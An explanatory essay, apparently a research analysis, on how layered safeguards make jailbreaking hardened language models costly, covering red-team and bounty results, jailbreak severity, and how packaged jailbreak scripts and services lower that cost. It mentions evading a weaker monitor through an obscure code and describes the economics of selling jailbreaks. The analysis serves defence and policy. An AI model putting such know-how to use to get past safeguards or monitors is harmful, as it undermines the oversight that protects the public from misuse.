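# How automation erodes the skill barrier that protects hardened language models

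## What is the skill barrier, and what is it supposed to prevent?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in text and computer code. Some of what these models can do would help a person write malicious software or grow a dangerous pathogen, so developers add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Nobody has yet built safeguards that hold against every attempt. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledged in its January 2026 post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. Developers can still harden a model by strengthening its safeguards and testing them against people who try to get past them. Getting harmful help then takes skill, time and money. This requirement is the skill barrier, and it is meant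 to turn away people who would misuse the model if it were easy but can't manage it when it is hard.

Car security works in much the same way. Although no system stops every thief, a good one stops the many people who would take an unlocked car but don't know how to defeat an immobiliser, the circuit that prevents the engine from starting without the right key.

### The layers of a safeguard

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of Claude, which the company trains to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. Refusal training alone is weak protection. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that an ordinary internet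 search turns up many jailbreaks that defeat the refusals of most current models.

That weakness is why developers put classifiers around the model. A classifier is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that reads what the user sends and what the model writes back, and intervenes when either looks dangerous. Anthropic builds its classifiers from a written list of rules. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the list divides uses into prohibited ones, clearly acceptable ones, and ones that might be acceptable but touch on the same dangers. The company generates artificial conversations of each kind and trains the classifier on them. In Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, a triggered classifier sends the request to a less capable model.

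Innocent and dangerous requests often look alike, so the developer has to choose whether to err toward blocking innocent requests or allowing dangerous ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier later cut the number of blocked questions by about 85%. The first generation of classifiers also raised Anthropic's computing costs by 23.7%, though Cunningham et al. (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system that costs about a fortieth as much to run as their baseline classifier.

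Monitoring uses slower, more accurate programs to search past conversations for misuse, or for jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed. It cannot take back an answer that the user already has. By February 2026, Anthropic had given this layer less priority in its biological and chemical safeguards because the results had not been actionable enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still names offline detection as one of the company's main layers.

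The last layer, action against accounts, also relies on monitoring. A developer can ban a user or apply stricter rules to them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk. Anthropic (2026) reported disrupting misuse in seven areas, from cyber operations to fraud, between December 2025 and August 2026. Someone looking for a jailbreak will usually fail many times first, and risks losing the account in the process.

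Refusal training is meant to make the model decline harmful requests, and a classifier checks each output before it reaches the user. Monitoring lets people review activity afterwards, and a ban keeps out users already caught misusing the model.

These layers protect only the routes on which a developer runs them. On other routes, a person faces little more than the model's own refusals. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its biology classifiers, and one life sciences company may use up to 10,000 such exemptions. There have also been unplanned gaps, including one that lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that after disclosing this gap, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, although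 the new rating was still no higher than "low".

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests that the classifier was blocking out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them, so whoever has it can ask many harmful questions without needing a new trick for each.

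Researchers test this by fixing the questions in advance. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and checked whether any single attack could get answers to all of them as detailed as an undefended model's. No attack did so in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a model with permission to test it.

Developers care about reuse because the projects that worry them most would take a long time. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works for only one afternoon would not be enough to finish, and neither would one that makes the model's answers worse, as many do. The company therefore concentrates on what it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks, which work across a subject and leave the model's abilities intact. Anthropic is not certain of this reasoning, and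 it has less confidence in its safeguards if someone could extract a full plan in a single session and carry it out alone.

The case for worrying mainly about universal jailbreaks is even weaker in cybersecurity, because a single answer that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software can do damage even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, published in July 2026, allows a higher rating for this reason.

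By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the expert time needed to find one had risen about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. In June 2026, Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

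### Getting an answer and using it

Someone who gets a model to help with a harmful act still needs the skill, materials and time to carry it out. We can call these requirements the execution barrier, to distinguish them from the skill barrier that protects the model.

Anthropic's severity scale separates expertise in a subject from expertise in handling language models, which discussions of AI misuse often conflate. Its capability gain score concerns expertise in hacking, and reflects whether the jailbroken model speeds up professionals or only helps beginners. Its ease of weaponization score concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. People can also have one kind of expertise without the other, such as an experienced virologist who has never tried to trick a chatbot, or a hobbyist who breaks chatbots for fun but has never worked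 in a laboratory.

A trial that Anthropic ran with Claude Opus 4, its leading model of May 2025, isolates the execution barrier. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but not Claude. The other had a version of Claude without safeguards, so nobody needed a jailbreak. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the plans an average score of 63% with the model and 25% without it. Every participant still ran into what Anthropic called critical failures, even though nobody had to make the plan work in a laboratory. AISI similarly warns, about its own jailbreak results, that a model's compliance does not establish that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

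But the execution barrier is getting lower. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers directly only to vetted users, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. The same month, the company said that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Self-driving cars would similarly let people who cannot drive steal cars, so preventing theft would depend more on the locks.

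### Who relies on the skill barrier

Anthropic openly relies on the skill barrier. AI Safety Level 3 is the set of stricter protections that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, and its biological and chemical part is aimed at people with something like an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic has since described the targets as threat actors "with relatively modest resources and expertise". According to the 2025 report on these protections, they are mainly intended to limit the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks, and finding one takes experts significant effort. Anthropic does not aim the protections at narrower jailbreaks, or at single facts that anyone can look up. It wrote that full robustness is probably impossible for any model, but that Fable 5's classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce".

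OpenAI states its goal more strongly, writing before Astra's release that its safeguards "must robustly prevent" malicious actors from using the model to attack well-protected systems. Its published results are more modest. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, leaving classifiers and account monitoring as further layers of defense. So OpenAI also depends on repeated attempts being slow, expensive or likely to attract notice.

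When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it also focused on novices, defining its "High" level of biological risk by whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies that level to all three models in the family, including the cheapest, so the skill barrier has to stop novices from misusing inexpensive models too.

### The argument in four premises

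The reasoning behind hardening, which developers seldom lay out in one place, comes to this:

1. Hardening raises the effort that a successful attack takes.
2. Most would-be misusers cannot supply that effort themselves.
3. They cannot cheaply borrow it from someone who can.
4. They cannot get equivalent help elsewhere.

If all four premises hold, hardening a model reduces misuse. Each premise can also hold only partly, or only for some kinds of harm, and it matters which one fails.

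If hardening adds no real effort for attackers, the safeguards annoy honest users and stop almost nobody else. That is roughly the case with refusal training alone, if Anthropic is right about the jailbreaks in public circulation. The premise that hardening adds effort is at least the easiest to check, because a developer can pay people to attack its model and count the hours they take.

It is harder to establish whether would-be misusers lack the skill, because developers never meet most of them. If many are capable or patient, a higher barrier will slow them down and may give the developer time to notice them, but it will not stop them. The premise that they lack the skill may be weakening. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, could give well-resourced actors significant uplift (how much a model adds to what a person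 could do without it) if it had no safeguards at all. The company has also warned that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Once a model is useful to experts, its safeguards have to hold against them too, and they are the people a skill barrier is least likely to stop.

Borrowed skill could undo the barrier even if hardly any misusers had skill of their own. A car thief doesn't need to understand immobilisers if somebody sells a gadget that defeats them. When skill is easy to borrow, the typical misuser's ability no longer matters. The barrier then depends on whether the best attackers share or sell what they find, and how long it works before the developer blocks it. Scripts and paid services that package a technique for others make borrowing easier, and so do AI models that search for jailbreaks themselves.

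Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that a black-market sale is unlikely. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, so a seller would have to rely on every customer not to report it for the money, and buying would increase each customer's risk of detection. Investigators hired by Anthropic found no universal jailbreaks in the private forums and markets they tried to enter, although the company granted that they might have failed to get into the right ones. It also admitted that fixing the jailbreaks its own testers found had taken longer than it hoped. The bounty argument seems sound for someone who sells the jailbreak itself, but it is weaker for a seller who keeps the jailbreak secret and charges for access to the model's answers, because those customers could report only the service.

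A public incident in June 2026 tested the premise about help elsewhere. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic reasonably presented this as evidence that the jailbreak was minor, but it is equally evidence that blocking those particular requests on Fable 5 would have denied an attacker very little.

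The severity scale's scoring reflects the same idea. In its example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have rated as severe in December 2021. The same jailbreak rates zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Withholding a given kind of help therefore becomes less valuable as other tools become able to provide it. Where equivalent help exists, a misuser who is refused will probably move to another model or method, and hardening the first model further does not prevent that. Some of the alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, and users can strip out their safeguards altogether.

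## How much expert effort does it take to get past a hardened model?

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) bears directly on the first premise, that hardening raises the effort of an attack. The fortyfold rise mentioned earlier is based on two times in this report. An expert took 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later.

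### Ten minutes and seven hours

Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The testers posed as attackers and tried to get answers that the developer's policies forbid. An attack counted as a success only if it was universal and made the model comply with a high proportion of the harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse. According to UK AISI, the universal jailbreaks it finds yield answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

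The fortyfold ratio compares two different tasks. On the earlier model, it took the expert 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public, while on the later model the expert had to invent a new one. The comparison leaves out the time it took someone to develop the public attack. The later developer did make progress, since a ready-made attack was no longer enough. But if the new jailbreak had leaked, the next person might have needed only minutes again, at least until the developer blocked it.

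The comparison also covers only two models. UK AISI doesn't name them or say whether the same company built both. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), says the rise happened "between model generations", which suggests a general trend that two measurements can't establish. The release also cautions that the tests were controlled and do not assess real-world risk. UK AISI listed no newer timed comparison among its red team's posts up to November 2026.

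Government testers may also have access that outsiders lack. When UK AISI searched for jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. If the experts in the timed comparison had similar access, an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed more than seven hours.

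Seven hours is much longer than 10 minutes, but it is still about one working day, which is little work for anyone who has the skill and a serious reason to use it.

### Variation between subjects and developers

The longer time applies only to the best-defended part of a well-defended model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's testing team, described a model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Times also varied by developer. Among the latest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours.

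UK AISI found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Even within a single category of misuse, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, so there was no skill barrier for those requests, however long an expert needed for other requests.

This is partly because developers build some safeguards for only one subject. For example, a classifier that detects requests about biological weapons won't block fraud. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to defend, because the developer can block more without annoying honest users. The institute also saw much less progress where users can download a model or train it further themselves.

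This unevenness helps explain why public accounts of jailbreaking contradict each other. Davies observed that a model can look very robust in its developer's documents while people on social media quickly post harmful things it has written. Both can be accurate, since the posts often concern subjects the developer has defended less. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. An AI hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026). An answer displayed to a Fable 5 user is weak evidence of a jailbreak, because Opus 4.8, the older model that handles Fable 5's flagged requests, may have written it.

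More capable models were slightly harder to trick in a public competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that organises contests in attacking AI systems, but capability was a poor predictor of robustness. UK AISI compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R squared was 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA score accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness.

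The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. An R squared of 0.097 can't show that by itself, because the other 90% of the variation could reflect many things, including chance and the choice of test. The comparison within one model is better evidence, because the model is equally intelligent whatever the request. Intelligence alone can't explain why getting past its defences takes five hours for biology and 10 minutes for something else.

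A more capable model can even be easier to attack. UK AISI gives the example of an attacker and a model communicating in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

### Human testers against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's records from 2026 concern cybersecurity rather than biology, and they cover much more testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes hacking tasks that included exploiting vulnerabilities and writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so if a tester failed to get one done, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than a lack of ability in the model.

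Outsiders attacked these safeguards through two bounty programmes, run by Anthropic and Gray Swan, which reward people for finding jailbreaks. UK AISI tested the final launch version, and Anthropic also hired specialist firms to attack the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, reports a longer test by one of those firms, Trajectory Labs.

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
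|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two narrow ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five on another technique | A working exploit for Firefox and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
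| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |

The public bounty is weaker evidence than it sounds because its 1,000 hours are an estimate. That averages about 36 seconds per attempt, so many of the attempts were probably quick tries rather than patient work. Anthropic also later gave a different total, thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5, which is more than the bounty alone. Neither total should be added to the 1,700 hours that Cunningham and colleagues reported, since those came from a different test with its own definition of success.

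Anthropic lists several other reasons for caution about the bounties. Without API access, participants could not have programs send requests directly to the model, so they could not use highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The private programme was short, and its identity checks limited the number of participants. Anthropic later turned it into paid hourly work, partly because the task was so hard that participants might have lost interest.

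UK AISI got further than the public bounty in a small fraction of the time. Its red-teamers combined manual and automated methods, and within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After roughly two more days, the attack sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. The red-teamers could not reliably get it to complete a long task, though they were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that these results were interim, and that the time taken does not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models, because the institute was adapting its methods to long tasks during the testing.

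Total hours are therefore a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes. A thousand people who each try for an hour may all get stuck at the same early stage, while one experienced team spends its third day building on the first two. Failed hours also put no upper limit on the effort needed, because they show only that nobody found a jailbreak under certain conditions. The seven-hour figure does measure how long a particular success took. Anthropic itself expects its classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", a much more modest claim than the bounty total might suggest.

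Other specialist firms had mixed results. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task and failed. ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not complete any of the tasks. Trajectory Labs did better with a custom program and repeated attempts. It had developed its attack on an earlier version of the safeguards, however, and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. So changing the safeguards can delay an attacker by days even when it does not defeat the attack.

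Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that one was permitted work on finding and fixing a flaw. In the other 10, the testers had requested only material that Anthropic's policy allows, without revealing their overall aim. Four of those 10 sessions led to a working exploit, but a less capable model had to supply the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, though it does not report measuring this. If that is right, the testers gained little from Fable 5.1.

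Anthropic's main claim about Fable 5.1 is that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. For example, a universal jailbreak would be critical if it were easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, and if the model added a great deal to what attackers can already do. This claim is narrower than having found no universal jailbreak, because one that a skilled team spent weeks developing and kept secret might not count as critical.

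OpenAI's published figures are harder to convert into hours of expert effort. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges, based on its own tests and on internal and external attempts to break the model. It also checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work. The higher refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra also suggests greater robustness, but that rate depends on which attacks are in the test and doesn't measure how long an expert would need to invent a different one.

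These records also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another upgrade in November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. The company calls the new model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards strong, but Trajectory Labs spent its 74 hours on the predecessor.

### What expert hours leave out

The evidence supports the first premise for well-defended subjects on well-defended models. A skilled person now needs hours or days to invent an attack on them, when it once took minutes. But Davies called time "a pretty rough metric", and it is especially rough as a measure of how much misuse the barrier prevents.

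Nobody can convert the time an expert needs into the time a novice would need. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but gives no figure. There may be no sensible figure, because many novices would give up or lose their accounts before they succeeded, and some would never succeed. A model that takes an expert seven hours to get past could therefore be an almost complete barrier to a novice working alone.

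The experts are improving too. Davies said that over two years of testing, whenever defenders made progress, the institute's attackers responded with more sophisticated systems. A test records how long a team took with the tools and experience it had at the time, but not the years it spent gaining that experience. The same team might break the same model faster a year later.

The time it takes to jailbreak a model is also a poor measure of whether its answers are useful. UK AISI says a jailbroken model is nearly as accurate as a similar model without safeguards, but the model without safeguards may also be wrong, or give advice that a novice can't follow. Anthropic's hacking tasks are a stricter test because the tester has to make the model carry out the task and can simply check whether the exploit works, whereas there is no equally simple way to check laboratory advice.

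The most serious omission is the effort needed to use a jailbreak that someone else has already found. The 10-minute result comes closest to measuring this, but an expert chose and applied the attack. Anthropic's severity scale includes the problem under "discoverability", which is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that took a week to develop scores high if its inventor posts it online.

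Known jailbreaks seem to be becoming less effective. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is probably too low, because testing stopped when Anthropic suspended access. Another of Anthropic's outside testers tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 with harmful cybersecurity requests, and none worked. That tester used only public techniques and single requests, so its result does not rule out the 11 that 0DIN found.

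Developers can also block a known attack after people have started using it. Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier aimed at the technique that had led to the US export controls. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anyone who had only copied the technique would then have to wait for someone else to find a new one.

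## How does one attacker's skill become a tool for others?

An expert who spends days inventing a jailbreak can hand it to someone else in minutes. Packaging means turning a technique that requires skill into a script, program or service that people can use without that skill. It is the main way a would-be misuser could make up for a lack of expertise.

The idea is much older than language models. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, presented an early version at a conference in July 1998, as Coffee reported in *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System* (1998). Schneier pointed out that an attack is difficult only for the first person who uses it, in response to companies that dismissed some attacks as too difficult for ordinary criminals. Everyone else runs that person's script, much as a 15-year-old can fire a pistol without knowing ballistics.

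Schneier wrote in *Secrets and Lies* (2000), "Only the first attacker has to be skilled; everyone else can use his software." In one of his examples, a satellite television broadcaster loses almost nothing when a hobbyist builds a decoder in a basement, but it might lose millions of subscribers if someone publishes a code that anyone can type into a remote control.

Taken literally, the sentence is too strong, because using someone else's software can take some skill too. According to Collier, Clayton and colleagues in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, a buyer of criminal software has to find a seller among the scammers, pay an often high price, get the product to work, and turn the results into money.

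Turning an attack into a tool is most useful when the attack works on many targets. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) compares mechanical locks, which a burglar has to pick one at a time, with electronic hotel locks, where a single design flaw may let someone make a card that opens every door. A universal jailbreak is a bit like that card, since all of a hosted model's users share the same model, but it is less dependable because a model can respond differently to the same request each time.

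### From discovery to service

Packaging can go through several stages, and the user needs less skill at each one.

| Stage | What the next person gets | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nothing, because the expert keeps the technique | All of the skill |
| Written recipe | An explanation of the technique | Enough experience with models to apply it, adapt it and notice when it fails |
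| Script | Code that applies the technique | The ability to run code and fix errors |
| Program with an interface | A box to type a request into | A working account and some idea of what to ask |
| Service with customer support | Answers, and help when something breaks | Money and a seller who delivers |

In biology, the execution barrier remains at every stage, but in cybercrime the service can sometimes carry out the whole attack, so the customer needs almost no skill.

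Anthropic's severity scale measures part of this progression. Its score for ease of weaponization reflects how much effort and skill an attacker who already has the recipe needs to produce a working attack. A technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low, but its score can rise without any change in the model if somebody writes a program that does the prompting and retrying.

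Collier and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in cybercrime. A very small core of people develops ways to break into computers, and a slightly larger group packages and sells them. Many more people run the resulting scripts, and an even larger group, with little technical skill, buys services. The researchers interviewed people who run "booters", services that knock a website or an online gamer offline by flooding them with traffic. Activists originally did this by jointly flooding a target from their own computers. Smaller groups then used networks of hijacked machines, and eventually the owners of such networks rented them to gamers who wanted to disconnect an opponent.

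Zeus, a program for stealing from bank accounts that appeared in 2007, also went from product to service. Its first buyers paid several thousand dollars a copy, then had to set it up for a particular bank and find their own way to get it onto victims' computers. When the source code leaked, the market for the program itself disappeared, so people in the Zeus community began charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it for others, which made it easier for beginners to use.

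Criminals packaged browser flaws in the same way, as exploit kits, and now also sell malicious AI services. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a study that documented 212 of these services on underground markets.

Packaging an attack as a tool also makes it hard to judge attackers' skill from their attacks. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A "sophisticated attack"?*, observe that reports call almost every cybercrime sophisticated, even very ordinary ones. When an attack really is sophisticated, the skill behind it may belong to whoever wrote the tool.

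### The cost per user

Suppose that discovering a jailbreak costs F, that n people share it before the developer patches it, and that each of them also has costs of their own, m, such as an account and the time to learn the tool. If they split the cost of discovery equally, then

cost per user = F/n + m

Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,000 to discover (F) and each attacker who uses it has $20 of their own costs (m). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reported no universal jailbreak below $14,000 for the two best-defended models it tested. A lone attacker would pay $14,020. If 200 people shared the jailbreak and split the discovery cost equally, each would pay $90, of which $70 would go toward discovery.

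| People sharing the jailbreak | Cost per user if F = $14,000 | Cost per user if F = $140,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,020 | $140,020 |
| 10 | $1,420 | $14,020 |
| 200 | $90 | $720 |
| 2,000 | $27 | $90 |

If a jailbreak costs ten times as much to discover but ten times as many people share that cost, the cost per user stays the same. The higher discovery cost, F, still matters because someone has to pay it before there are any customers, and may decide that too few will come.

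Sharing a jailbreak does not reduce m, the costs each user bears individually. If the developer adds $200 to the cost of discovery, each of 200 users pays $1 more. If it adds $200 to each user's own costs, for example by banning accounts that are expensive to replace, each user pays $200 more. Bans and identity checks could therefore do more against a widely shared jailbreak than making the model harder to jailbreak, if they catch the people using it. A service that supplies its own accounts would bear those costs first, but would probably pass them on to its customers.

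The price of a jailbreak may be very different from the cost the formula gives. A seller with no competitors can charge much more than $90. Someone who finds a jailbreak for fun and posts it online charges nothing, so each user pays only m, however much the discovery cost.

If the developer patches the jailbreak every month and someone has to find a new one from scratch each time, discovery costs $168,000 a year. If the same 200 people still split that cost, and each pays m again every month, a year's access costs each of them 12 × $90, or $1,080, compared with $90 without patching. A lone attacker would pay $168,240.

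Someone who needs the model for only a month still pays $90, as long as 200 people share that month's jailbreak. Suppose instead that the 200 people each need one month, spread evenly over the year. Without patching, they could all have used the same jailbreak, but patching leaves each jailbreak with only about 17 users, so a month's access costs about $860. Frequent patching is therefore most effective when customers are few or come and go.

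The assumption that every replacement jailbreak costs as much as the original probably overstates attackers' costs. Trajectory Labs, for example, adapted an existing attack to Fable 5's launch safeguards rather than starting again. If each replacement cost half as much as the first jailbreak, the yearly cost for each of 200 permanent users would fall from $1,080 to $695. Replacements could also cost more than the original if the easiest weaknesses run out.

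### Secrecy and resale

The formula leaves out the effect of the number of users on how long the jailbreak lasts. The more people know about it, the sooner the developer is likely to hear of it. Crypto-Gram (2001), Schneier's newsletter, described how the danger from a software flaw grows as news of it spreads from the person who found it to other hackers and then to the public. With a hosted model, this spread can also end the danger, because the developer can patch the flaw for everyone. A seller needs enough customers to recover F, but each new customer could leak the jailbreak or report it for a bounty.

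Selling a recipe is especially risky, because a buyer can copy it and resell it for less. A service that sells only answers avoids this, but its requests still go through the developer's model, where the developer can see them. Hundreds of customers sharing a few accounts would probably look suspicious, and spreading them over many accounts takes money and work.

A service that keeps its technique secret is also hard to score for discoverability on Anthropic's severity scale. People outside the service may be unable to obtain the technique, but anyone who can pay can use it. A low score would then correctly reflect how hard the technique is to obtain but understate the risk.

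### Why openly sold criminal goods are often poor

Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), doubted that customers in the criminal markets of their time got anything worth having. Sellers in online chat channels were offering stolen card numbers for between 50 cents and $12, which made little sense when the available balance was several thousand dollars.

Herley and Florêncio's explanation is that these were markets for lemons, a term from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. In such a market, the seller knows how good the product is and the buyer doesn't. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that a seller will accept any price above the product's quality, and that a buyer would pay up to one and a half times the quality if they could see it. At a price of 0.80, sellers offer only products with a quality below 0.80, so the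 average is 0.40. A buyer who knows this will pay at most 0.60. Lowering the price to 0.60 drives out more of the good products, and the average falls to 0.30. No price suits both sides, although both would gain if buyers could see the quality.

Criminal markets also have "rippers", sellers who take the money and deliver nothing. Herley and Florêncio treat them as a tax on every purchase. In their example, a card number sells for $3.50, a working one yields $35 of fraud, and buyers insist on doubling their money on average, which implies that 80% of the cards come from rippers. Software is even harder to judge than card numbers. Some kits for building fake bank websites contained hidden code that sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author as well as its user.

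Capable criminals can avoid this tax by working with partners they already know. Herley and Florêncio conclude that the open market is mostly for newcomers, people without connections, and those who cheat them, and that the goods sold there are easy to get but hard to profit from.

Someone buying a jailbreak can't see how many other people have bought it, or whether the developer is about to patch it. Herley and Florêncio noticed the same problem with mailing lists for scams, which become less useful each time someone uses them. A buyer can at least try a jailbreak before relying on it, but a novice asking for laboratory advice may not be able to tell a correct answer from a confidently worded mistake, or know which model wrote it.

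However, I don't think the argument proves that nothing good is for sale. It is mostly economic reasoning. None of the main market studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had confirmed a completed sale, and the 80% comes from assumed numbers. Later forums also have better ways to build trust. Collier and colleagues describe reputation systems and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives the goods. Monthly subscriptions also help, because a seller who stops delivering loses the next month's fee.

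Good jailbreaks might reach the market even though good card numbers don't. Somebody who can drain a bank account has little reason to sell access to it cheaply, but somebody who is good at tricking chatbots may neither know how to hack a company nor want to, so selling the jailbreak could be the easiest way to profit from it.

### The work of running a service

Even an honest seller with a good product has a lot of dull work to do. The booter operators whom Collier and colleagues interviewed spent most of their time on maintenance and support. They had to rent and configure servers, move when a hosting company banned them, and help customers who had trouble paying or didn't understand the product. Few competent people were willing to manage the servers, and a booter could quickly lose its reputation when a manager left. The researchers found that boredom led to burnout, which led some operators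 to withdraw their services.

Someone selling access to a jailbroken model would have similar chores, plus replacing banned accounts and finding a new jailbreak after each patch. Some of this work grows with the number of customers, so sharing doesn't lower its cost per customer. If support cost $30 per customer in the earlier example, the $90 would become $120. The least skilled customers probably need the most help and so cost the most to serve.

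### Central patching of hosted models

Many packaged attacks on ordinary software work because somebody has failed to install a fix. Coffee reported Schneier's complaint that high-profile attackers mostly used other people's scripts on holes that had long been public but that administrators had not bothered to close. The developer of a hosted model doesn't have to rely on users to install a fix, because a single change to the safeguards applies to everyone who uses the model through the protected routes.

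Udell noted in an October 2000 review, *Bruce Schneier's book Secrets and Lies*, that defenders can also benefit from the ease of copying, since only one clever person has to find a fix and spread it. Hosted models come closer to this than most software did in 2000, when millions of people still had to install each fix themselves.

After the US government's order of 12 June 2026 over the Amazon jailbreak, Anthropic had a new classifier running by 1 July, 19 days later. Fable 5 was offline in the meantime, so the 19 days don't show how long a jailbreak would survive on a model in use. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. OpenAI had an easier case with GPT-5.6. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber capabilities "within hours", but OpenAI says it dealt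 with them before the public release, so customers had no chance to share them on the released model.

A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about, and some of those are hard to patch. Anthropic says that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. Its severity scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability of the model and would take a long time to block.

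Developers also can't patch copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. They can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. A packaged jailbreak for the old version can keep working indefinitely, and as more people use it, the cost per user falls towards m.

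## What did exploit kits do to the skill barrier in cybercrime?

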